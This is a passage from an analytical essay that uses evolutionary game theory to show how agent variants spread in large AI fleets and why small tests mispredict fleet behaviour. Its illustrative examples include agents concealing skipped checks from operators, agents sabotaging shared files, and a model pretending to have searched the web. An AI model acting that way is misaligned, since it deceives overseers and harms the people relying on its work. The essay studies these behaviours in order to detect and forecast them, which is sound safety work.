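Mathematically, this is a problem about the order of two limits. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, compared what happens when selection first becomes very weak and the population then grows with what happens in the reverse order. If selection weakens first, a single variant's chance of takeover is about

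1/N + (w/6) × (a + 2b − c − 2d)

and the one-third law holds. If the population grows first, any variant that does worse than the residents while rare (b < d) has a chance that falls to zero faster than 1/N. Leaving aside borderline cases, a variant then beats the neutral benchmark only if it does better than the residents while rare and is also favoured by the risk-dominance condition, a + b > c + d.

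No real fleet is at either limit. As with a fixed advantage, which result is the better guide depends largely on the product of population size and selection strength. If selection in the note-format game were 100 times weaker, the variant's chance in a fleet of 10,000 would again be about 1.4 times that of a neutral variant, as it was among 100 agents. A developer who cites the one-third law therefore also needs to show that selection in the fleet is weak enough for the law to apply.

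The comparison between the two directions of takeover is more robust. Sample and Allen found that it depends on whether a + b > c + d in both orders. In the note-format game, the new format is about 4 times as likely to take over the old one as the reverse in a population of 50, about 19 times in a population of 100, and about 10 trillion times in a population of 1,000. A small test can identify the risk-dominant type without showing whether that type will start to spread in the fleet.

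A very high payoff between variants can remove the barrier even in a large population. Nowak and colleagues considered a variant that earns an enormous amount from other copies of itself, but whose payoff from residents (b) is slightly less than what residents earn from each other (d). As the payoff between variants grows, the chance of takeover approaches b/(b + d) if residents earn nothing from variants and payoffs alone determine success. With b = 1 and d = 1.1, this is almost 48%. But if agents meet at random in a fleet of 50,000, each of two copies would meet the other in only about one in 50,000 of its encounters, so the payoff would have to be large enough to matter despite that.

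### The very long run

So far, we have assumed that a takeover is final. In practice, agents may change without copying a successful peer, for example when an update goes wrong or an agent tries something new. These random changes can move a population out of a uniform state, and in a coordination game the population moves back and forth between the two conventions. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the random changes become ever rarer.

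In 1993, the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed how to find such states. The basic method is to count how many agents must switch by mistake at about the same time to tip the population from one convention to the other. With a threshold of 20%, two mistakes among ten agents are enough to tip the group to the new format, but tipping it back takes eight. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time using the new format, which is the risk-dominant one.

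The waiting time, however, rises steeply with fleet size. Suppose every agent chooses the best response to the last round but makes a mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others. Ten agents using the old format would need two mistakes in the same round to reach the threshold, which happens about once every 12 rounds. Fifty agents would need ten, which happens about once in 6,300 rounds. Five hundred agents would need 100, which happens less than once in 10³⁰ rounds.

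When agents imitate one another and new variants are rare, the chances that each type takes over from the other are enough to predict how much time a population spends with each in the long run. Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof proved this in 2006 for a broad class of imitation processes. If each type arises equally often in a population of the other, the share of time spent with a type is proportional to its chance of taking over. In the note-format game, a population of 50 agents would spend about 81% of its time with the new format, a population of 100 about 95%, and a population of 1,000 practically 100%.

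The time until the first change also depends on N. If one new copy appeared each day and either took over or died out before the next one appeared, the new format would take over a population of 50 agents after about 39 days on average. The average wait would be 70 days for 100 agents, almost five years for 1,000, and about a billion years for 10,000. A larger fleet would probably produce new copies more often, but even with 100 a day, the average wait for 10,000 agents would be about ten million years.

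The old format is then metastable and would outlast any deployment. The convention a large fleet starts with is therefore a much better forecast than the stochastically stable one. A harmful convention that the fleet already follows could likewise survive even if a better one were available and agents kept trying it.

Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait need not grow with the population if agents respond only to a few neighbours. If one of an agent's two neighbours has adopted the new format, the agent sees a share of 50%, which is already above the threshold. Committed agents, which hold one position whatever the others do, could also shorten the wait by supplying much of the missing share at once.

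### When the fleet grows

These calculations assume a constant N, but companies often start with a few agents and add more. Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, simulated a single variant in a population that started with 100 members and grew as 100 × t^g, where t is time, starting at 1, and g sets the speed of growth. Members imitated each other in pairs, and both types multiplied at the same rate, so growth favoured neither.

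In coordination games with a low threshold and fairly weak selection, the variant took over most often when the population grew at an intermediate speed. While the population is small, chance can move the variant above or below the threshold. Growth then strengthens selection relative to chance, which keeps the variant on whichever side it has reached. If growth is too slow, a variant that has risen above the threshold by chance has time to fall back below it. If growth is too fast (g of about 1 or more), selection eliminates the variant before chance can lift it above the threshold.

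The one-third law can also fail when the population grows. Ashcroft and colleagues ran a million simulations for each combination of settings with g = 0.5. Even when the threshold was at or slightly above one third, stronger selection could raise the variant's chance of takeover, whereas it would lower that chance in a population of constant size.

The same mechanism could carry a variant from a test group into a fleet. In the note-format game, a single copy in a group of 50 has about a 6% chance of reaching 15 copies at some point. If the company then copied the whole group 200 times to make a fleet of 10,000, the variant would start with 30% of the fleet and have a 99.9% chance of taking over. If it had started as a single copy in the full fleet, its chance would have been 2.6 in a trillion. Before expanding a test group, the company would need to check what share of the group each type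 makes up, even if the group has caused no trouble.

In coexistence games, growth can preserve a mixture permanently. Ashcroft and colleagues simulated a game in which the variant's stable share was 80%. When the population size was constant, every run ended with one type lost. When the population grew fast enough, some runs kept both types because chance could not shift the mix quickly enough to eliminate one. In those simulations, losses stopped long before the end.

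Fleets may also shrink and grow as demand changes. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that there may be no rule like the one-third law for populations whose size fluctuates. A tester would then have to simulate the fleet's expected changes in size along with the game.

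## Repeated and stochastic games in which small and large populations favour different strategies

In a small group, an agent can get ahead by making the others do worse. Suppose an agent locks shared files that other agents need, which delays it a little and delays them much more. If the operator copies the agents with the best scores, only relative success counts. In a group of ten, locking the files may lower the others' average score by more than it lowers the agent's own, but in a fleet of 50,000 the same damage hardly changes the average.

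### When harming others pays

Using the payoffs from the previous section, let b be what a variant earns from a resident, c what a resident earns from a variant, and d what residents earn from each other. A single variant never meets itself, so it earns b. Each resident meets the variant in one of its N − 1 encounters and other residents in the remaining N − 2, so it earns

[c + (N − 2)d] / (N − 1) = d − (d − c)/(N − 1)

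The variant therefore starts ahead if

b > d − (d − c)/(N − 1)

With b = 2.9, c = 1 and d = 3, the variant gives up 0.1 to reduce its partner's payoff by 2. It earns 2.9 in a group of any size, while residents earn 2.78 on average in a group of 10 and 2.96 in a group of 50. The variant starts ahead only if the group size N is 20 or less. More generally, it starts ahead only if its partner's loss (d − c) is more than N − 1 times its own loss (d − b). In a fleet of 50,000, the partner's loss would have to be about 50,000 times the variant's.

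*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that evolutionarily stable players in a finite population act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, which biologists call spite. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

A spiteful variant can also take over. If two copies of the variant meet and each loses payoff both by harming the other and by being harmed, each earns 0.9. The payoff difference between the variant and the original is then the same at every share, so the formula for a fixed advantage applies. With pairwise imitation and a selection strength of 1, a single copy takes over a group of 10 with probability 16%, compared with 10% for a neutral variant. The probability is 0.33% in a group of 50, compared with 2%, and 0.003% in a group of 100, compared with 1%. A tester who looked only at which variant won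 among ten agents might adopt one that cuts everyone's payoff from 3 to 0.9. Recording the group's total output would reveal this loss.

Some kinds of harm are not diluted in a large fleet. Schaffer's analysis also covers contests with more than two players, in which one player can affect several others at once. A variant starts ahead if it lowers its average competitor's payoff more than its own. For example, an agent that corrupts a file that every agent reads might lower its own payoff by 0.1 and every other agent's by 0.2. It would start ahead in a fleet of any size, and a test of 50 agents would correctly predict this.

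The standard definition of evolutionary stability assumes an infinite population, so it misses these effects. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) note in *Evolutionary multiplayer games* that the standard condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for stability in small populations. The residents who earn 3 from each other meet the condition, yet a spiteful variant can invade a population of 20. In the example by Taylor and colleagues, residents fail the condition but still resist a variant in a group of 50. The stricter definition by Nowak and colleagues handles both cases correctly.

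### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. Each player gains 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1. In a single round, a player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If the same two players meet repeatedly, as two agents do when they take turns checking each other's code, each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

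Several simple strategies use only the previous round. Tit-for-tat repeats the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a new class, the zero-determinant strategies, which force a straight-line relationship between the two players' average payoffs no matter what the partner does. They are named for a determinant that equals zero in the proof.

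*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) studies how these strategies fare in populations. An extortioner ensures that its gain over mutual defection is χ times its partner's, where χ > 1. With the payoffs above and χ = 2, one extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Against a partner who always cooperates, it earns 3 − 5/7, or about 2.29 per round, while the partner earns 3 × 5/7 − 1, or about 1.14. If the partner cooperates only half the time, both earn half as much. The partner therefore earns the most by always cooperating, even though the extortioner earns twice as much.

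Two extortioners earn nothing from each other, because each cooperates less often than the other until both stop. This limits how well extortion can do once it spreads. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the extortioner averages 0.84 per round and its partner 0.42, but two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 each. The hardest case for win-stay, lose-shift is when only one player uses it. That player earns 0.42 from every partner, while each extortioner earns 0.84 from one partner and nothing from the other N − 2. The two averages are equal at N = 3, and in any larger population win-stay, lose-shift earns more at every mix of the two types, even though it loses every match against an extortioner. In general, it has this advantage when the population is larger than 1 + χ.

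Hilbe and colleagues then introduced ten million random strategies into simulated populations, one after another. The chance that each one replaced the resident strategy was its exact fixation probability. Only very small populations spent more time near extortion than chance would predict, and with the payoffs used, extortion no longer had good prospects in populations of more than ten players. As populations grew, strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift took over and average payoffs rose. A test with five or ten agents could make a game look much more exploitative than it would be with 100.

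*Outlearning extortioners* gives an example with an even lower boundary. The extortioner has the advantage in a population of two, but selection can favour an "unbending" strategy, which resists extortion, in populations of three or more.

These results depend on which other strategies are present. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed only permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift, defectors dominated at every population size they examined. Adding extortioners changed the outcome in larger populations. An extortioner earns the same as the defectors around it, so extortion can spread among them by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then displace the extortioners. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise found that extortioners in sufficiently large populations are only a temporary step from selfish to more generous strategies. A test without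 this intermediate type could predict lasting defection however many agents it included.

Extortion can persist in a large fleet if the residents cooperate unconditionally. With χ = 2 and the payoffs above, the population settles at 20% extortioners and 80% unconditional cooperators. Extortioners could therefore invade a fleet of agents trained to help regardless of what their partners do, and adding more such agents would not protect it. Win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat and permanent defection can each invade the mixture.

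Large populations also offer less protection against extortion when the two partners come from different populations, because extortioners then never play against members of their own population. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts (organisms living with the host). When both sides evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Something similar might happen between one company's rarely updated purchasing agents and another company's fast-adapting sales agents, and a test using only one company's agents could not detect it.

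### Why generosity does better in larger populations

Extortion is only one kind of zero-determinant strategy. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which accept the larger share of any loss when cooperation breaks down. If the partner earns less than 2, the payoff from full cooperation, its shortfall is g times the generous player's, with g between 0 and 1. A generous player therefore never earns more than its partner.

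Stewart and Plotkin call a resident strategy robust if no single variant has more than the neutral chance, 1/N, of replacing it. Under weak selection, they proved that a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible strategy exactly when

g ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

In a population of two, g would have to be 1, which rules out any generosity. In very large populations, g need only be about one half. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability meets the condition only if that probability is at most 24% in a population of 10, 27.6% in a population of 50 and 28.6% in a fleet of 50,000. A player who forgives a quarter of defections therefore fails the condition in a test of ten agents but meets it in any population of 14 or more. The limit changes little beyond 50 agents, so a test of that size would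 be a good guide to how forgiving a robust strategy can be in a larger fleet.

In simulations, a thousand populations of 100 players evolved from extortion towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. They kept the product of population size and selection strength at 100 for this comparison, so the result does not simply reflect stronger selection in larger populations. They also ran contests between well-known strategies in populations of 2 to 1,000. Defectors tended to win in the smallest populations, but generous strategies and win-stay, lose-shift soon overtook them as population size increased. Which of these strategies did best depended on the mutation rate and the other strategies available.

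### Games in which actions change later payoffs

In a repeated game, the payoffs stay the same from round to round, whereas in a stochastic game the players' choices can change the game they play next. A full description of a stochastic game lists the players, the possible states of their environment, the actions open to them in each state, the payoffs, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each set of actions. For example, agents that maintain a shared test suite play a stochastic game if neglecting the suite makes everyone's later work less productive.

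Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, simulated populations of 100 players who moved between two prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating always reduced a player's own payoff by 1, but it raised the partner's by 2 in the first game and by 1.2 in the second. Players entered the first game only if both had cooperated in the previous round. They cooperated little when they had to repeat either game forever, but often when they could move between the two.

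The stability of win-stay, lose-shift helps explain why. If one of two such players defects once, it saves the cost of 1. In the next round both defect and earn nothing instead of 1 each. They then cooperate for one round in the poorer game, where each earns 0.8 less than in the richer one. The total loss of 1.8 exceeds the gain of 1. If they could play only the richer game, the loss would be 1, equal to the gain. In general, with a cost C and benefits B₁ in the richer game and B₂ in the poorer one, the strategy is stable when 2B₁ − B₂ ≥ 2C.

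This condition does not contain N, but population size still affects whether defectors can take over. Against a permanent defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round, always in the poorer game. The defector therefore averages 0.6 and its partner −0.5, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 1 each. By the invasion condition above, a single defector starts ahead only among four or fewer players. The general fixation formula gives its chance of taking over, with the model's selection strength of 1 and no accidental moves:

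| Population size | Chance that one defector takes over | Relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 10.1% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.11% | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.0009% | 0.0009 |

With five players, the defector starts at a slight disadvantage but still takes over more often than a neutral variant would. With 100 players, the size used in the simulations, it is about a thousand times less likely to take over than a neutral variant. A test of five or ten agents would therefore miss most of the protection that win-stay, lose-shift gives a larger population.

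Hilbe and colleagues also varied the benefits, error rate, selection strength, mutation rate and weight of future payoffs. The stochastic game kept its advantage if errors and mutations were rare, selection was strong enough and players gave the future enough weight. In another version, groups of four contributed to a shared pool whose returns depended on how many had contributed in the previous round. Players cooperated 90% of the time if a single defection immediately removed the extra return, 77% if returns fell gradually, and 68% if they fell only after everyone had defected. If returns never fell, players cooperated only 15% of the time. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) later studied how cooperation depends on what players know about the state of their environment, in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*.

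### Small groups inside a large fleet

Agents in a large fleet may work with only a few partners. Whether spite helps a variant spread then depends on which agents the operator compares. Suppose a fleet of 50,000 works in fixed teams of ten and contains one copy of the spiteful variant from the first example. The variant earns 2.9, its nine teammates earn 2.78 on average, and everyone else earns 3. If copying happens only within teams, the team is effectively a population of ten, and the variant has a 16% chance of taking it over. If the operator ranks the whole fleet together, the variant starts at a disadvantage because it earns less than every agent outside its team.

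If the chance of copying changes in proportion to the payoff difference, the variant gains on average only when more than 45% of its comparisons are with teammates. Even after taking over its team, it would have trouble spreading further, because its team's agents would earn 0.9 each while agents on other teams earned 3. A separate leaderboard for each team could therefore preserve spiteful agents that a single leaderboard for the fleet would remove.

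Extortioners can die out even in small neighbourhoods. Szolnoki and Perc (2014) simulated players who met only their neighbours on a network in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*. Extortion died out whatever the payoffs when players imitated one another in pairs. It could survive when players switched to strategies that would do better against their current neighbours, if either defection was tempting enough or some players had many more neighbours than others. A tester would need to know whether agents copy successful peers or work out their own replies, as well as how many partners they have.

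Population size can also change how often the same agents meet. The models of extortion and generosity assume that every pair of players meets repeatedly, however large the population is. If each agent does 100 jobs with randomly chosen partners, it meets each partner about 11 times in a test of ten agents and twice in a test of 50. In a fleet of 50,000, it would almost never meet the same partner twice. Agents could then no longer reward or punish one another directly, and the larger fleet might cooperate less than the small test, the opposite of what the models predict. Keeping partners together in fixed teams would restore the repeated game, and a test with teams of the same size could reproduce it.

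In stochastic games, what matters is how many agents share an environment. Suppose each agent intends to cooperate but defects by mistake once in 1,000 rounds, and the better game requires everyone to cooperate. Four agents would meet this requirement in 99.6% of rounds, and 50 agents in 95%. If 50,000 agents shared one environment, they would practically never meet it, but if the same fleet were divided into separate groups of four, each group would meet it as often as four agents in a test.

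## How often rare variants arise, and whether a test contains one

A single copy of a variant usually disappears, but a fleet may produce the same variant many times. The number of times it arises is normally proportional to the number of agents, because it can appear in any of them. For a fixed advantage, the fixation formula gives the chance that one copy takes hold, which levels off or falls as the population grows. A tester needs both numbers to predict whether a variant will ever succeed.

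### Arrivals times the chance of taking hold

Suppose N agents each do k tasks, a variant arises with probability u per task, and each copy takes hold with probability φ. The expected number of successful invasions is N × k × u × φ. If arrivals are rare and independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − e^(−Nkuφ)

Suppose a variant arises once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 50 agents doing 100 tasks each covers 5,000 tasks, so it has about a 5% chance of containing the variant. A fleet of 100,000 agents doing 100 tasks each covers ten million tasks, so the variant would arise about 100 times. If each occurrence has a 1% chance of taking hold, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The variant would therefore probably be absent from the test and later take hold in the fleet.

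Rare variants arise more often in larger fleets, but this does not always lead to more takeovers. A neutral variant arises 1,000 times as often in a fleet of 50,000 agents as in a test of 50, but each copy is 1,000 times less likely to take over, so neutral takeovers begin at the same rate in both. If a variant has a 1% advantage, copies that go on to take over arise about 78 times as often among 10,000 agents as among 50. If it has a 1% disadvantage, such copies arise about 1,800 times less often among 1,000 agents than among 50.

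The formula for at least one success also assumes that arrivals do not cluster. Agents that run the same model may fail together on the same input, so a fleet could go a long time without the variant and then receive many copies at once.

### What a clean test rules out

If a variant arises with probability p per task, the chance that n independent tasks contain no example is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no example in n tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

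For 5,000 clean tasks, the limit is 0.06%, or one in about 1,700. A fleet doing ten million tasks could still produce 6,000 copies. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the 50 agents would need to do 6,000 clean tasks each. For the test to show with confidence that the fleet would produce less than one copy on average, the agents would need to do 30 million clean tasks in total, three times as many as the fleet will do.

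Whether a test contains a rare variant depends on the number of independent tasks. If variants arise inside single agents, one agent doing 300,000 tasks is as informative as 300,000 agents doing one each. But if a variant appears only after an agent has built up months of notes, or only when many agents write to the same file, extra short tasks do not help. The tester must also recognise the variant. If a monitor detects only half of all cases, the test needs twice as many tasks to set the same upper limit on how often the variant arises.

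OpenAI has done this kind of counting on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. They set their detection threshold for new kinds of misaligned behaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, which is also the limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no such behaviour. They also warn that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

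### Variants that need two changes

Some variants gain an advantage only after two changes. Suppose an agent stops recording which checks it has run, which doesn't affect its score. Later the agent, or a copy of it, also stops running the checks. It now finishes more jobs, and the operator can't tell from the record that it skipped the checks. If it had skipped them while still keeping the record, the operator would have noticed and replaced it.

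Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, studied this problem in cancer, where a cell may need two mutations. The intermediate type, with only one mutation, may take over the population before the second occurs. But the complete variant, with both mutations, can also arise while the intermediate type is still rare, which biologists call stochastic tunnelling. An observer would then see the old type give way directly to the complete variant.

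The more likely route depends on population size. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, explain why by following the descendants of one intermediate agent. If the intermediate type is neutral, its line has roughly a 1/T chance of surviving for T generations. A line that survives that long has typically grown to about T agents, so its members, summed over those generations, provide about T² opportunities for the missing change.

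Suppose the missing change occurs once in a million agent-generations. To be likely to produce it, a line must last about 1,000 generations and reach about 1,000 agents, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 1,000. In a population much smaller than 1,000, no line can grow that large, so the intermediate type must first take over the whole population by luck, with probability 1/N in a population of N agents. The population then waits for the missing change. The shift between these two routes therefore occurs at a population of around 1,000 agents.

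Durrett and Moseley (2015), in *Spatial Moran Models I. Stochastic Tunneling in the Neutral Case*, give the corresponding theorem. Let u₁ be the rate of the initial change and u₂ the rate of the change that completes the variant. If N is much larger than 1/√u₂ and much smaller than 1/u₁, the average wait for the first complete variant is

1 / (N × u₁ × √u₂)

generations. With both rates at one in a million, a fleet of 50,000 would wait about 20,000 generations. In a test of 50 agents, the intermediate type would need about a million generations to produce a line that takes over, and the test would then wait another 20,000 or so for the missing change. Below the boundary, adding agents hardly shortens the wait for a successful intermediate line, since more lines start but each is less likely to take over. Above it, doubling the fleet halves the wait.

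These figures cover only the first appearance of the complete variant, which can still die out. Weissman and colleagues account for this risk by multiplying the rate of the missing change by the variant's advantage. With a 1% advantage, about 100 complete variants must arise before one takes hold, and the boundary rises from 1,000 to 10,000 agents.

Tunnelling is harder when the intermediate type does worse than the residents. If it has a 1% disadvantage, its line will rarely grow much beyond 100 agents. In a large fleet, the chance that one intermediate agent leads to a successful variant falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. Among 50 agents, chance largely outweighs the disadvantage, and the intermediate type still takes over about 1.5% of the time. So a small test could pass through an intermediate stage that a large fleet would nearly always eliminate.

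The arrangement of agents can matter too. The mathematician Natalia Komarova proved that if agents stand in a line and copy only their immediate neighbours, the chance that a neutral intermediate agent leads to a complete variant depends on the cube root of u₂ instead of the square root. When u₂ is one in a million, this raises the chance from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Durrett and Moseley extended the work to grids of two or more dimensions, and found a much smaller difference in two dimensions.

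Some variants have an advantage only when two changes occur in the same agent. Someone running a small test can't wait for these variants to arise on their own. The tester can plant them, but planting each change separately would show no advantage from either, so the tester has to think of the combination and plant both changes in the same agent.

### When several variants compete

A successful variant usually spreads alone in a small test, but in a large fleet, other successful variants may arise and compete with it before it has finished spreading. Biologists call this clonal interference.

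Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of becoming a variant with a 1% advantage. In a fleet of 50,000, a variant that would take over without competition arises about once every 200 generations, and a takeover lasts about 1,360 generations. Up to seven such variants could therefore arise during one takeover. If their advantages cannot be combined, most of them must fail, so multiplying the number of variants that arise by the chance of each taking hold overstates how many take over the fleet. In a test of 50 agents, another such variant would arise during fewer than one takeover in 1,000.

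*Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013) reports that, in 40 yeast populations, beneficial mutations arose more often as population size increased but were less likely to survive competition.

Competition also changes which variants win. Consider a common variant with a 1% advantage that arises once in 10,000 agent-generations, and a rare one with a 5% advantage that arises once in a million. In a test of 50 agents, the common variant would be the first to take over about 98% of the time. In a fleet of 50,000, about three copies of the rare variant capable of taking over would arise while the common one was still spreading, and they would probably overtake it. A tester who predicted the fleet's winner from the small test would then be wrong, even with a perfect measurement of the common variant's advantage.

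Schenk, Zwart and colleagues (2022) found a similar shift in bacteria in *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*. They exposed small populations and populations 100 times larger to an antibiotic. Both evolved resistance through similar numbers of mutations, but the small populations relied more on mutations that arise often, and the large ones more on mutations with large benefits.

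*Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) measures the predictability of evolution as the chance that two identical populations follow the same path, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible paths. With three equally likely first changes, this chance is one third for the first step. If one change has an 80% chance of winning and the others have 10% each, it is 66%. In the paper's three-change model, the chance for the first step approaches 100% as the population grows, because the best variant is more likely to be present and to win.

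Over many steps, however, predictability can fall again as the population grows. Szendro, Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size*, simulated evolution using measurements of how eight mutations, alone and together, affect the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. They calculated the entropy of the paths and endpoints, which is zero if every run is the same and rises as the runs spread over more outcomes. As population size increased, entropy first fell and then rose.

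This pattern depends on Nμ, the supply of agents with one new change, and Nμ², the supply of agents with two, where N is the number of agents and μ is the mutation rate. When Nμ is small, which change appears first is a matter of chance. As Nμ grows, the best single change is usually present and outcompetes the others. Once Nμ² is large enough, pairs of changes also compete, including pairs in which each change is harmful on its own, and populations can evolve along many more paths.

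If agents change once in 100,000 generations, Nμ reaches 1 at 100,000 agents and Nμ² reaches 1 only at ten billion. A fleet of 50,000 would then be in the range where predictability still increases with fleet size. If agents rewrite their own instructions and 1% of them change in each generation, Nμ reaches 1 at 100 agents and Nμ² at 10,000. The same fleet could then be less predictable than a group of a few hundred.

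*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) found that populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take an immediately useful change instead of reaching a better variant that required two changes, the first of them harmful. In larger populations, the simple change took longer to spread, which left more time for the two-change variant to arise among members without the simple change. A medium-sized test might therefore show agents settling on a simple shortcut when a large fleet would find a more elaborate one.

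### Forecasting behaviour that the test did not show

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failures occurred, but a tester can learn more by measuring how close each case came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that any one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may produce a harmless answer in the test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one.

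Their method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a larger deployment.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). Under the straight-line rule, each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

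Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 test queries for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful output. For most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this was cheap to compute. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries:

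| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 1.3 a factor of about 20. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error for the worst query by about 0.7, or a factor of five. For the chance of at least one harmful output, forecasts from 1,000 queries got only slightly worse as the deployment grew from 10,000 to 500,000 queries.

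Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of agent variants. One model received about 100,000 different system prompts, which are standing instructions for how to act, and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%.

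All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The method also depends on only ten test results, so an unlucky sample can change the slope of the line.

Researchers have since found ways to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and adjust how much each answer counts to correct for the change. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also found that harmless-looking rewording can greatly change the risk. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10^(−12) to 0.15% in the worst of 25 rewordings. A test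 that uses one wording per task could therefore badly misjudge the arrival rate in a fleet whose users phrase the same request in thousands of ways.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. They set a series of increasingly severe thresholds and multiply the chances of passing from one to the next. If 10% of cases pass the first of four thresholds, 10% of the remaining cases pass each later one, and 30% of those that pass all four show the target behaviour, its probability is 3 in 100,000. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution against reading the results as rates in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates for probabilities as low as one in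 a billion.

When Williams and colleagues checked their predictions against what happened after release, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. If the environments had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

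### Why occurrence does not predict spread

All of these methods predict how often a behaviour occurs when models answer separately. Some occurrences may be one-off errors, which do not count as variants, so even if a forecast of 100 occurrences were exactly right, there could be fewer than 100 variants.

The same number of arrivals can also lead to very different outcomes, and an elicitation probability doesn't distinguish between them. If all 100 occurrences in a fleet of 100,000 were heritable, the chance that any would take over is about 0.1% if they are neutral, about 63% if they have a 1% advantage, and practically zero if they have a 1% disadvantage.

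The forecast of occurrences can also fail once a variant starts to spread. Agents read one another's messages, so a behaviour that appears in one agent changes the inputs of others. The deployment queries then no longer come from the test distribution, and one occurrence can make the next more likely. Simulating the next reply in a conversation, as Williams and colleagues do, does not capture this feedback.

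A tester can estimate how often a variant arises by running many agents separately, and how likely it is to take hold by planting copies in groups. Both estimates need to be precise. Suppose the tester already knows that the fleet will produce 100 copies, and plants one copy in each of 300 groups, where it never takes hold. By the rule of three, the chance of a copy taking hold is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Even if that limit also applied at fleet size, the chance that at least one of the 100 copies takes hold could still be as high as 63%.

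## Who meets whom, and how contagion scales

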